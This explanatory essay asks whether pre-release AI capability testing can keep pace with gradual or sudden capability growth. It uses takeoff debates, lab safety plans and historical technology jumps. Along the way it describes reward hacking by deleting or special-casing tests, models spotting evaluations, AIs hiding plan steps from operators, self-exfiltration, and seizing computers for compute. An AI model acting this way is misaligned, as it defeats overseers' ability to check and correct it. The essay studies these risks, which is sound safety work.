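# Gradual or sudden growth in AI capability, and whether evaluation can keep up

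## What do continuous and discontinuous growth mean, and what must evaluation do in time?

AI developers and governments test new AI systems before wide release for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. The testing can take weeks, and AI keeps improving in the meantime. Testers' ability to keep up therefore depends partly on whether AI improves in small steps, in leaps or at an accelerating rate.

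In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson publicly debated how AI capability would grow. Yudkowsky expected a single system to improve itself until no one could control it. Hanson expected growth across many projects at once, though very fast by ordinary standards. "Takeoff" is now the term for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Those who expect a gradual takeoff, among them the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, tend to think that people will see faults in weaker systems while they can still fix them. Those who expect a jump, or a burst of AI systems improving AI, doubt that people will have that chance.

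### From a new model to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, including what it can do when someone works hard to get its best performance. The result helps a developer decide whether to release the model, and with what protections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's process. The company picks a level of ability at which someone could do severe harm with a model, translates that level into a score on a set of tasks, and adds protections if the model reaches the score.

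Evaluators can build the tasks before the model exists. They start from a specific route to harm, say an attack on the computers that run a power grid, and work out which skills the attacker would need. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) describes a common test of hacking skill in which evaluators hide a "flag" on a target computer and the model passes if it finds it. Evaluators also run their tests on human experts, novices or older models, because a score is hard to interpret without a comparison.

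The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability so that the test does not understate it. Evaluators rewrite the prompts, give the model tools such as a command line, let it try many times and keep the best attempt, or train it further on similar tasks. These methods can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory bug. Other researchers then built better software around the same model, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. A plot of those scores over time would have shown a large jump, although the model had not changed.

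The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* equates the gains from elicitation with those from using five to twenty times more computation in training. According to the figures Shah and colleagues use, computation for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so an evaluation with careless elicitation could miss gains equivalent to about one to two years of that growth.

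How long the tests themselves take depends on what they turn up. The AI Security Institute sorts them into tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results.
- If those suggest a worrying increase, staff spend another one to two weeks on elicitation by hand and on new ways of attacking the model's safeguards.
- For a large jump in capability, or a worrying result in the tier before, outside experts probe the model and volunteers may attempt tasks with and without its help. That takes several weeks.

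The institute called these tiers a work in progress, but the logic is hard to avoid: testing takes longest when a model has jumped.

Passing a test proves that a model has the ability, at least on tasks of that kind, but failing proves much less, since the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may have elicited it badly. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper bound. Some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response, according to a release for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the news agency AAP carried.

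Once the test results are in, someone has to decide what they mean for release, and engineers have to put the safeguards in place: training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use, limiting who has access, and protecting it from theft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 request for comments from the US standards agency, describes consistent practices for AI evaluation as only beginning to emerge. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by Princeton researchers, summarizes the draft guidance as running from choosing the tests to reporting the results, so the release decision and the safeguards are additional steps. The evaluation cycle is the time from having a new model to having tested it, judged the results and added any safeguards it needs.

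Developers try to give themselves time to respond by using a safety buffer, which means setting a warning threshold somewhat below the dangerous level of ability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this can fail. A model may improve enough between one test and the next to pass both levels before anyone checks. Or the warning ability and the dangerous ability may arrive together, in which case more frequent testing would not help. How likely either failure is depends on how capability grows.

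### Continuity and speed

Growth is continuous when it roughly follows the trend of past progress, and discontinuous when it departs from that trend. *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, treats continuity as a measure of how surprising the growth is. Speed is a separate matter, since either kind of growth can be fast or slow.

Firearms improved slowly and continuously. The clumsy arquebus of the 15th century gave way to the musket and later the rifle, and at most points the next gun was somewhat better than the last. Explosives improved slowly but discontinuously. The power in a kilogram of explosive rose gradually for centuries, then jumped in 1945 with the atomic bomb.

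The clearest examples of fast, continuous growth are models of the future. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) contains one in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field in 18 months, with no sudden jump in capability. The usual example of growth that is both fast and discontinuous is Yudkowsky's scenario, often called "foom". In it, a system becomes able to improve itself, which no earlier system could do to much effect, and surpasses human abilities within days or hours.

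The word "continuous" can mislead because it sounds reassuring, but a mathematically continuous curve can still rise almost vertically. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* records that some people in the debate prefer "gradual" or "incremental" for this reason.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, written for a study of jumps in the history of technology, measures how surprising a jump is in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention takes it to 800. That rise of 200 equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. It happened in 5 years, so the jump counts as 95 years. AI Impacts records only jumps of ten years or more, but someone with a few weeks to test a model may have to care about much smaller ones.

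### Four shapes of growth

The made-up scores below show how an AI system's capability might develop over four years.

| Shape | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Gain each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 100 | 104 | 108 | 112 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Level shift | 100 | 104 | 116 | 120 | 4, 12, 4 |
| Slope change | 100 | 104 | 112 | 120 | 4, 8, 8 |
| Runaway | 100 | 104 | 112 | 128 | 4, 8, 16 |

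A level shift is a single step up, after which growth returns to its old rate. In year 3 the score rises by 12, which is three years of progress in one, so it is a two-year jump by AI Impacts' arithmetic. A slope change is a lasting change in the rate. Both series are at 120 in year 4, but evaluators must respond to them differently. After the level shift, they have one unusually large gain to deal with, and then their old routine works again. After the slope change, every later round of testing has to cover twice as much, unless the rounds become twice as frequent. In a runaway, the yearly gain keeps growing, so no fixed schedule is enough for long.

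The slope change and the runaway both score 100, 104 and 112 in the first three years, so nobody could tell from those scores which was under way. By year 6, the slope change would reach 136 and the runaway 224. AI Impacts accepts a new, faster trend only after two surprises in a row. This is a sensible guard against noise, but with one score a year it would take two years.

The runaway is also hard to classify as continuous or discontinuous, because the answer depends partly on what people had good reason to expect. Its gain doubles every year. A forecaster who had noticed this would find each score exactly on trend, while one who drew a straight line through the first two scores would report a jump in year 3 and a bigger one in year 4.

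### Continuity in time and continuity in inputs

Whether growth is continuous also depends on what it is measured against. Shah and colleagues base DeepMind's safety approach on an assumption they call approximate continuity. If inputs (computation, data and research effort) increase fairly gradually, they expect no large jump in general capability. They do not make this assumption about growth over calendar time.

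Suppose a score rises by 4 points each time the inputs double, and the inputs double once a year. That gives the steady series. If AI systems then take over much of the research and the inputs double three times in a single year, the score rises by 12 points that year. Plotted against time, this looks like the level shift, but plotted against inputs, it is three ordinary steps. A new training method that added 12 points for a single doubling would be a jump on both charts.

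Whether growth looks continuous depends partly on how the input is measured. Many forecasters use effective compute, which Tom Davidson's report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy defines as a measure that combines computation with the quality of the algorithms. This puts different sources of progress on one scale, but it also counts a much better algorithm as a jump in the input, so the output looks smooth more or less by definition. Claims of continuity in inputs are more convincing when someone has measured the inputs separately from the results.

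Continuity in inputs helps evaluation. A developer controls how much computation goes into a model, so it can stop after each doubling, test the model, and use the trend to prepare for the next one. But it has to be willing to stop, and three doublings in a year leave only four months for each. Shah and colleagues accept this, and say AI would have to do much of the safety work too, so that the labour for testing grows along with the labour for capability. That seems plausible for automated tests, but less so for a study of how much a model helps human beginners, which needs the beginners' time.

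### Two kinds of takeoff

People also disagree about what is taking off, and some define takeoff in terms of capability. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond all of humanity. He called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. Davidson measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could automate all of them.

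Christiano, quoted by AI Impacts, defines slow takeoff in terms of economic output. Takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year, several times the present rate, so even a "slow" takeoff would still be the fastest growth in history.

The two kinds of definition can give opposite answers about the same events. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* shows this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that it does not. If the AI part starts at 1% of the economy and quadruples every year while the rest stands still, total output goes from 100 to 103, 115, 163 and then 355. Output more than doubles in the last year without having doubled over any four years before that, so Christiano's definition makes this a fast takeoff, even though AI's contribution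 grew at the same rate throughout.

In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo describes a scenario in which economic output rises slowly but takeoff is fast for someone worried about losing control of AI. A government puts most of the country's computing power into one human-level system, which costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. That is far too expensive to transform the economy, but the system is clever enough to neutralize the people who might have stopped it. Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, adds that AI's cognitive abilities could improve rapidly but smoothly for several years, yet the change could seem sudden to people outside the AI companies, who mainly see physical technology.

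So two people can argue about "slow takeoff" and disagree only about words. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organization RAND, find that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement about advanced AI. People with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

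The dispute is about whether capability will stay close to its past trend, and whether that determines if evaluation can keep up. These two questions need separate evidence, because the answer to one doesn't settle the other.

AI capability can outpace testing even when it grows smoothly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that if AI capability rises faster than the capability to control it, the gap between them widens, even if both grow smoothly. The paper also notes that a widening gap may still be small. Sarma and colleagues warn that if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions.

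Testing can still work when some capabilities improve suddenly. Shah and colleagues think that sudden gains are tolerable if they are rare, confined to narrow skills and not large enough to take a model from hopeless to reliable in one step. Barnett and Thiergart, who are much more pessimistic about evaluation, grant that thorough tests could catch even a sudden new ability before release, in time to stop outsiders from misusing it. They do not extend this to a model with harmful aims of its own, because such a model could do damage inside the company, during training or internal use, before the tests were finished.

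## Why would gradual progress let evaluation keep up?

Hardly anyone believes that evaluators could take an AI far beyond human ability, test it for a few weeks and then vouch for it. The hope behind gradual progress is more modest. Each new system would be only a little more capable than one that people had already tested and corrected, so they would never face many unfamiliar problems at once. The argument has four premises:

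1. Before each stronger system, there is a slightly weaker one.
2. The weaker system has the same faults as the stronger one, in a milder form.
3. Developers can find those faults and fix them before the stronger system arrives.
4. The fixes carry over to the stronger system.

Suppose a company trains an AI agent to write software and rewards it whenever its code passes a set of tests. A weak agent may cheat by deleting a test that its code cannot pass. Engineers notice the missing test, change the training so that cheating no longer earns a reward, and keep that change when they build the next, slightly better agent. If this works every time, the company will have had plenty of practice correcting weaker agents before any agent is good enough to do serious damage.

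The first premise follows from continuity only if someone builds and tests the weaker systems along the way. If capability rises smoothly with inputs such as computation, a system is possible at every intermediate level, but a developer that uses ten times as much computation as before can skip those levels.

Gradual progress only partly supports the idea that weak systems show the faults of strong ones. Two agents with nearly equal scores have similar abilities, but a small gain in ability can change what a fault looks like. If a weak agent deletes a test, a slightly stronger one might instead write code that recognizes the test and gives the right answer only for that test. Engineers who check only for missing tests would not notice this.

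Whether developers can find and fix faults in time depends on how fast AI improves and how good the tests are. Continuous progress can still be fast, and the tests can still be poor. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, which gives one author's view rather than the institute's, argues that being able to predict a situation does not make it safer if the prediction is that things will go mad.

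A fix is more likely to carry over to the next agent when the step in capability is small, because the next agent resembles the last. But engineers cannot always tell from good behaviour whether an agent has learned not to cheat, or only not to cheat where someone will notice. These two lessons look the same until a later agent is better at hiding its cheating.

### Christiano's case for a slow takeoff

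*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) makes the best-known case that weaker systems will come first. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to work out than the thing itself. Many people are trying to build powerful AI, so somebody should manage the slightly worse version before anyone manages the full one. Christiano adds that the slightly worse version would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as the full version would bring. Evaluation depends on this second claim, because if the weaker systems were useless, companies might never finish or release them, and nobody would learn much from them.

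Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree largely about what the world will look like before superhuman AI arrives. Christiano expects AI to have radically changed the world by then, while Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the final technology may have almost none of the final technology's impact.

Christiano used this argument to forecast a slow takeoff by the economic definition, in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year. AI Impacts quotes a companion version with an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. The reasoning is that if weaker systems are nearly as useful as stronger ones, they should affect the economy before the stronger ones arrive. None of these doublings has happened yet, so the forecast has not been tested.

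A slow takeoff can still involve very fast growth. A comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* puts the borderline between slow and fast takeoff at roughly a tripling of AI output each year. Suppose people produce 100 units a year and AI produces just over 1. After four years of tripling, AI also produces 100, so total output has grown from about 101 to 200, and a little growth in human output completes the doubling. A year later AI produces 300, which doubles the total again to 400. This counts as a slow takeoff, although AI output has gone from about 1% of human output to three times as much in five years.

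Christiano argues that a slow takeoff would make it obvious that AI was transforming the world, and would give researchers some time to try out safety methods and policymakers some time to respond. But he thinks the whole process would take only a few years, and that people could easily fail to use that time well unless they had prepared.

Human evolution is the usual counterexample. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but build nothing like a nuclear plant, so a modest change in design seems to have produced an enormous change in ability. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for the ability to build things. Traits under selection change gradually, while other traits can change very rapidly as a by-product. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so usefulness should rise more smoothly.

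Christiano's argument is more reassuring about useful abilities than about dangerous ones. Developers do not aim for skill at deceiving evaluators or planning a biological attack, and by his reasoning, abilities that nobody is aiming for are the most likely to change abruptly. Skill at breaking into computers should still rise fairly smoothly, because it overlaps heavily with skill at programming, which developers do aim for. Skill at recognizing a test is less closely tied to anything customers pay for, so it may rise less smoothly.

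According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of their debate, Christiano argued for a slow takeoff but still put the chance of a fast one at about one in three.

### Two companies' safety plans

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both published safety plans that rely on gradual progress. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from 2025, contrasts two worlds. In a discontinuous world, AI would go suddenly from solving toy problems to changing everything. A company could only practise for that moment, by treating today's systems with far more caution than their abilities seem to call for. In a continuous world, the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work about as well as they can, is one in a series of increasingly useful systems. Companies make the next system safe by learning from the current one.

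OpenAI says it used to hold the first view and now holds the second. This is why it follows a policy of "iterative deployment": releasing a system, watching how people use and misuse it, and improving the safeguards for the next one. On this view, deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI's example of the older attitude is GPT-2, a 2019 language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs before drifting into nonsense. OpenAI at first withheld the full model for fear of misuse, and it now attributes that caution to a belief in a discontinuous world. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who was closely involved in the release, disagrees. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, a Fortune report, quotes Brundage as saying that none of the caution depended on expecting a jump. OpenAI released GPT-2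 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which Brundage considers entirely consistent with iterative deployment.

Brundage has the stronger argument, at least logically. Someone who expects gradual progress has reason to learn from each system, and can do so while being very careful with it. They should therefore release a model in stages and pause to examine it along the way.

The policy also depends on each system being much like the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's successive systems differ so little. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objected that gradual rollouts may expose the public to harmful abilities before anyone has dealt with them. That risk is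 acceptable if the harm is bad advice from a chatbot, but not if the model could help someone start an epidemic. OpenAI allows for this to some extent. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release only the tools the model had produced.

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind assume approximate continuity, meaning that general capability will not jump relative to inputs. They therefore need to plan only for AI that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than design safeguards that would hold against an arbitrarily powerful AI. They can also use trends to prepare in advance. For example, DeepMind can improve its detection of misuse if models seem likely to become good at hacking, and strengthen the closed environments in which it runs models if they might become able to smuggle out copies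 of themselves.

The less predictable progress is, the wider the safety margin has to be. Shah and colleagues think a company could respond to an occasional surprise with an urgent effort, but if progress were completely unpredictable, adequate protection would cost too much.

People who expect gradual progress have a general reason to expect few large surprises. Thousands of researchers, spending billions of dollars a year, divide AI development into many smaller problems. Some of these problems are alternative routes to the same improvement, so total progress is the sum of many contributions and one breakthrough adds only a little. Others involve parts that a system needs all at once, so after a breakthrough in one part, the system is still limited by the others.

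The bottleneck argument works well for a model that is weak in many respects. Suppose a cyberattack has five steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time, so it completes the whole attack about 3% of the time. If it suddenly becomes perfect at one step, that rises to only about 6%. But suppose instead that the model is already perfect at four steps and succeeds at the last one 5% of the time. If its success rate on that step jumps to 95%, its success rate on the whole attack does too. Evaluators who recorded only completed attacks would have had no warning of this jump, but scoring each step would have shown them that a single weakness was causing most attacks to fail.

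Shah and colleagues think such threshold effects will rarely matter, since other technologies have thresholds too and still seldom improve in sudden jumps. They worry more about elicitation. If someone outside the company discovered a cheap way to get much more capability out of a model already on sale, its users would suddenly have abilities that no one had tested for safety.

### Jumps in the history of technology

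The claim that other technologies seldom jump comes largely from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as the speed of a message across the Atlantic, gathered historical figures, and calculated how many years ahead of the earlier trend each new record came.

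A jump of at least 100 years counted as large. The researchers also judged whether it was "robust", meaning that the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside any plausible continuation of it. Ten events passed both tests:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
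| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
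| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7, 1987 | Warmest temperature of superconduction | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | More than 100 |

AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found at least one large, robust jump in 12 of them, or 32%. That share is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain a jump, and they call their figures a loose upper bound. *A prior for technological discontinuities* describes a separate check of 50 technologies, 12 of which had a "big" discontinuity. Its author guesses that a third of those 12 would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

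How rare large jumps seem also depends on how they are measured. In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) found an average of about one large, robust jump per trend every thousand years. Those jumps made up 14% of all the progress in the trends and 1.4% of new data points. In a field that progresses quickly, the rate per data point is probably a better guide than the rate per year. That rate may well not apply to AI, but if it did, twenty new data points would have about a one-in-four chance of including a large jump. Shah and colleagues cite the study as evidence that the base rate is fairly low. Grace, who led the work, agreed that jumps were "still not that common" but had found more of them than expected.

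Some details support the gradualists more than the total does. Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had the most jumps, with an average of 4.6 per trend against 0.7 for everything else. None of the six trends that measured how well a product did its main job had a large jump. That fits Christiano's view that progress is smoothest in what people actually want. The Paris Gun shot 25 miles into the air, against a previous record of about one mile, but it was inaccurate and carried a small payload. Grace suggests that others could have built such a gun earlier but had no reason to. This pattern is only partly reassuring for evaluators, because a test of one dangerous skill is closer to a measure of a single feature than to a measure of overall usefulness.

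The first transatlantic flight is a historical parallel to the five-step cyberattack. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could do about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of an ocean liner, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Planes then improved steadily in speed and range. This didn't affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until a plane could fly some 1,600 miles without stopping, and by then it was about four times as fast as the best liner. Intercontinental missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace points out that someone who had watched the separate trends for rockets and planes could plausibly have predicted the jump. So people may be able to foresee a jump in the result if they measure the things that lead up to it.

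However, evaluators may not be able to return to their old routine after a jump. Grace counted 15 trends with a sharp change in the rate of progress, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. The Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, and the superconductor of 1987 was part of a burst of discoveries. In terms of the four made-up series, a level shift is often the start of a slope change. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, but it suggests that evaluators should plan for faster progress after a jump.

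How far ahead of trend an advance appears depends on the curve used for the trend. The Great Eastern was 400 years early if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But naval ships had been growing along something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a fixed date. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early.

The study includes only two AI trends, one for chess programs and one for image recognition. Neither had a jump of ten years or more, and progress in chess was so smooth that a program four years ahead of the trend stands out. But training computation now grows fourfold a year, which amounts to a 256-fold increase over four years. The history is decent evidence against a leap of a century, but it provides little evidence about leaps of a year or two.

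### When the next system is different in kind

Even if progress is smooth, a fix may fail because the next system differs in some way its scores do not show. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this point in support of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in a passage that appears in *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI weak enough to test safely does not see overpowering humanity as a realistic option. An AI that does see the option is in a different situation, and a failed test would then be fatal. The weak AI's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about the strong one, just as an employee's honesty with petty cash is poor evidence of their honesty with a billion dollars.

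Their argument does not require a jump in capability, since it would be enough for ability to rise smoothly past the point where the option becomes available. They say in their supplementary material, quoted in *More Was Possible*, a review of the book, that thresholds matter little to the argument.

*Foom & Doom 1* raises the more radical possibility that someone will discover a new kind of AI, unlike today's language models, that needs very little research to go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability. Nobody would have released a weaker version, so nobody would have experience with one, and years of practice on language models might be of little use. OpenAI concedes part of this, describing lessons from earlier models, or from different training methods, as "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

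Shah and colleagues accept that a new kind of AI could break their assumption, and say they would then have to rethink their whole approach. They see no mature alternative to present methods, but admit that science has often changed in ways nobody foresaw. The more ordinary worry is that training has failed to make a model trustworthy. As a second line of defence against this, they would treat the model as a possibly disloyal insider, restricting what it can reach and monitoring what it does. These measures can work even when a fix to the model's behaviour has not carried over, so long as the model cannot find a way around them.

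Another reply starts from the observation in *Continuity Assumptions* that a sudden jump and a steep slope look alike from a distance, but the slope has points in between. If an AI comes to recognize new options along a steep slope, a developer that trains in small enough increments should produce some systems that only partly understand an option and attempt it badly, where evaluators can see it. I think this is the gradualists' best answer for faults that a system cannot hide. It is weaker for faults that a system can hide, because a system that partly understands an option may also recognize that it would fail, and so not try.

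In a clarification that appears in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier, who reviewed the book critically, denies thinking that gradual progress guarantees safety. Collier's complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares try to prove that present methods must fail, when it would be easier to defend the claim that the chance of failure is unacceptably high. This criticism may be right, but it gives evaluators little reassurance. A developer who wants to release a powerful model needs positive evidence that the safeguards work on that model, and a flaw in the book's argument does not provide it.

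### When small steps add up

Gradual progress can also make people less cautious. A company might be willing to release any model that is at most 20% riskier than its last one. Each release would seem reasonable compared with the one before, but after ten releases the risk could be about six times what it was at the start. If the company had been asked to make that increase in a single release, it might well have refused.

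A good safety record makes this worse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* warns that when growth is exponential, people who wait for visible harm will respond too late. Its example is GPT-2, where people who remember only that the caution looked silly have learned the wrong lesson. Brundage had a similar fear about OpenAI's account of that episode. According to Nolan, he thought it set up a burden of proof under which a company keeps releasing models unless someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

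Gradualists can reply that a series of mild problems also teaches people to take AI seriously. Christiano expects a slow takeoff to make the stakes obvious to everyone, including policymakers, whereas a jump would catch them unprepared. Which effect is stronger depends on how people and institutions respond, so it can't be determined from a curve of AI capability.

A practical remedy is to compare each model with a fixed standard instead of with its predecessor. The capability thresholds in DeepMind's plan work this way. A model that reaches one needs extra protection, however small its improvement over the previous model. If the imaginary company had set its limit at twice the risk of its first model, it would have approved three more releases and stopped at the fourth. This works only if the company measures the risk reasonably well and keeps the limit unchanged when a profitable model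 crosses it.

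## Why might a jump leave no time to test?

A limit on risk works only if someone tests a model near the limit before anyone builds one far beyond it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom both think developers may never get that chance, because the last step to a very powerful AI could be small and quick. Yudkowsky first argued this at length against Robin Hanson, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts from 2008. Bostrom makes his version of the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed many of the same questions in an online chat in September 2021.

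Yudkowsky expects a jump mainly because he thinks AI could improve itself. But he and Bostrom also describe how one could happen even if people did all the research.

### A missing ingredient

In 2008 Yudkowsky suspected that general intelligence might be like "a machine that becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". A car, for example, won't run without a fuel pump, even if every other part works. Bostrom imagines that programmers lack one key insight for years while they get everything else ready. Once someone has that insight, AI could go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

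A jump may be bigger if the insight behind it comes later. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, explains why in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). In some fields, computation can substitute for ideas, so steady growth in computation smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. In others, a good idea is more valuable when there is more computation to use it on. Suppose an old method gains 2 points each time computation doubles, and a new method gains 6. Discovering the new method after three doublings would raise the score by 12 points at once, while discovering it after ten would raise it by 40. Ngo tentatively guessed that AI was moving from the first kind of field towards the second.

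A jump can also come from a method that people already know about. *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes how progress can speed up abruptly when a fast-improving method overtakes a slow one. Suppose the best method scores 100 and gains 2 points a year, while a rival scores 40 and gains 20. The record rises to 102, 104 and 106 over the first three years. In the fourth year the rival takes the lead without anyone having a new idea, and the record goes to 120, then 140. Evaluators who tested only the best system would be surprised, but they could have seen the change coming by testing the rival too.

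Hanson doubted that a few insights could take anyone so far. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better tools, including tools for building tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a head start on a few key ideas were enough, the team should have pulled far ahead of everyone else. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

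Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI system may not work at all until its builders learn one trick, such as batch normalization, which makes neural networks easier to train. In a narrower reply in 2021, Christiano agreed that this happens all the time in individual projects, but he did not expect it at the leading ones, because they have already picked up the easy gains.

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Yudkowsky saw a clear break in the trend. Christiano thought the jump equaled a few years of progress and happened because a large laboratory had entered a field where a single programmer could previously hold the record. He didn't expect another such jump once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI. But he said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if spending went from $100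 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

So a missing ingredient is most plausible in areas that few people are researching. Evaluators therefore have some reason to expect smooth progress from the methods that every large company uses, but much less reason to expect it from a method that one small team is trying.

### A threshold like a chain reaction's

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, from 2008, tells the story of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other atoms. The important number is *k*, the average number of new splits that each split causes. If *k* is below 1, a reaction dies out. One split then leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*) splits, counting itself:

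| *k* | Total splits from one |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.9994 | About 1,700 |
| 1 or more | No limit, until something stops the reaction |

Fermi's team raised *k* by stacking layers of uranium and graphite and then pulling out rods that absorbed neutrons. On 2 December *k* reached 1.0006, and the reaction doubled in strength every two minutes. Fermi let it run for 28 minutes, so it doubled 14 times and grew about 16,000-fold. If *k* had been about 0.1% lower, at 0.9994, the reaction would have died out.

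Yudkowsky was mainly thinking of self-improvement, where *k* is the number of further improvements each improvement leads to. But in 2021 he described another threshold, which matters directly to evaluators. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave, because its operators would notice the other 5%, but it loses that reason once it is certain of hiding everything. Suppose a harmful plan takes 50 steps. If the AI has a 95% chance of hiding each step, it has only an 8% chance of hiding all of them. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to 95%. Smooth improvement in the AI's skill at hiding could therefore make a plan attractive that used to be foolish.

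Fermi was not surprised, because he had calculated that the pile would reach *k* = 1 between layers 56 and 57. Each time his team pulled the rod out a little, he could predict where the reading would level off. A reader commented below Yudkowsky's post that Fermi could do this because he had a precise theory. Nobody has such a theory for AI. Yudkowsky did not claim to have one, and doubted that any mathematics could predict the course of a jump quantitatively. Evaluators therefore cannot say how close a model is to such a threshold, or whether one exists.

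Even if there is a threshold, crossing it may leave some time to react. Fermi's reaction grew slowly because it depended partly on neutrons that atoms release after a delay. Yudkowsky says that in a plutonium accident that did not need these delayed neutrons, the reaction could double in a tenth of a second with the same excess of 0.0006. That is 1,200 times as fast as Fermi's. For AI, the time available would depend on how long each round of improvement takes and whether one round helps produce the next.

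### Unused computation and data

A new method could also exploit resources that older methods left unused, often called an "overhang". In 2008 Yudkowsky imagined an AI that runs on a thousand processors and needs fifty years to make its planned improvements. It then gets ten thousand times as much computing power by taking over poorly defended computers across the internet or renting more machines. Even if this makes it only ten times as fast, the fifty years become five. By comparison, the brains of human ancestors took about five million years to grow fivefold.

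Yudkowsky thought the hardware of 2008 might already be good enough for machines to think. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor of the time ran at two billion cycles a second. If people were just bad at programming computers to think, a good program could suddenly make thought vastly faster. Bostrom added that existing text could also contribute to a jump, because a machine that read as well as a person, but much faster, might learn an enormous amount from it.

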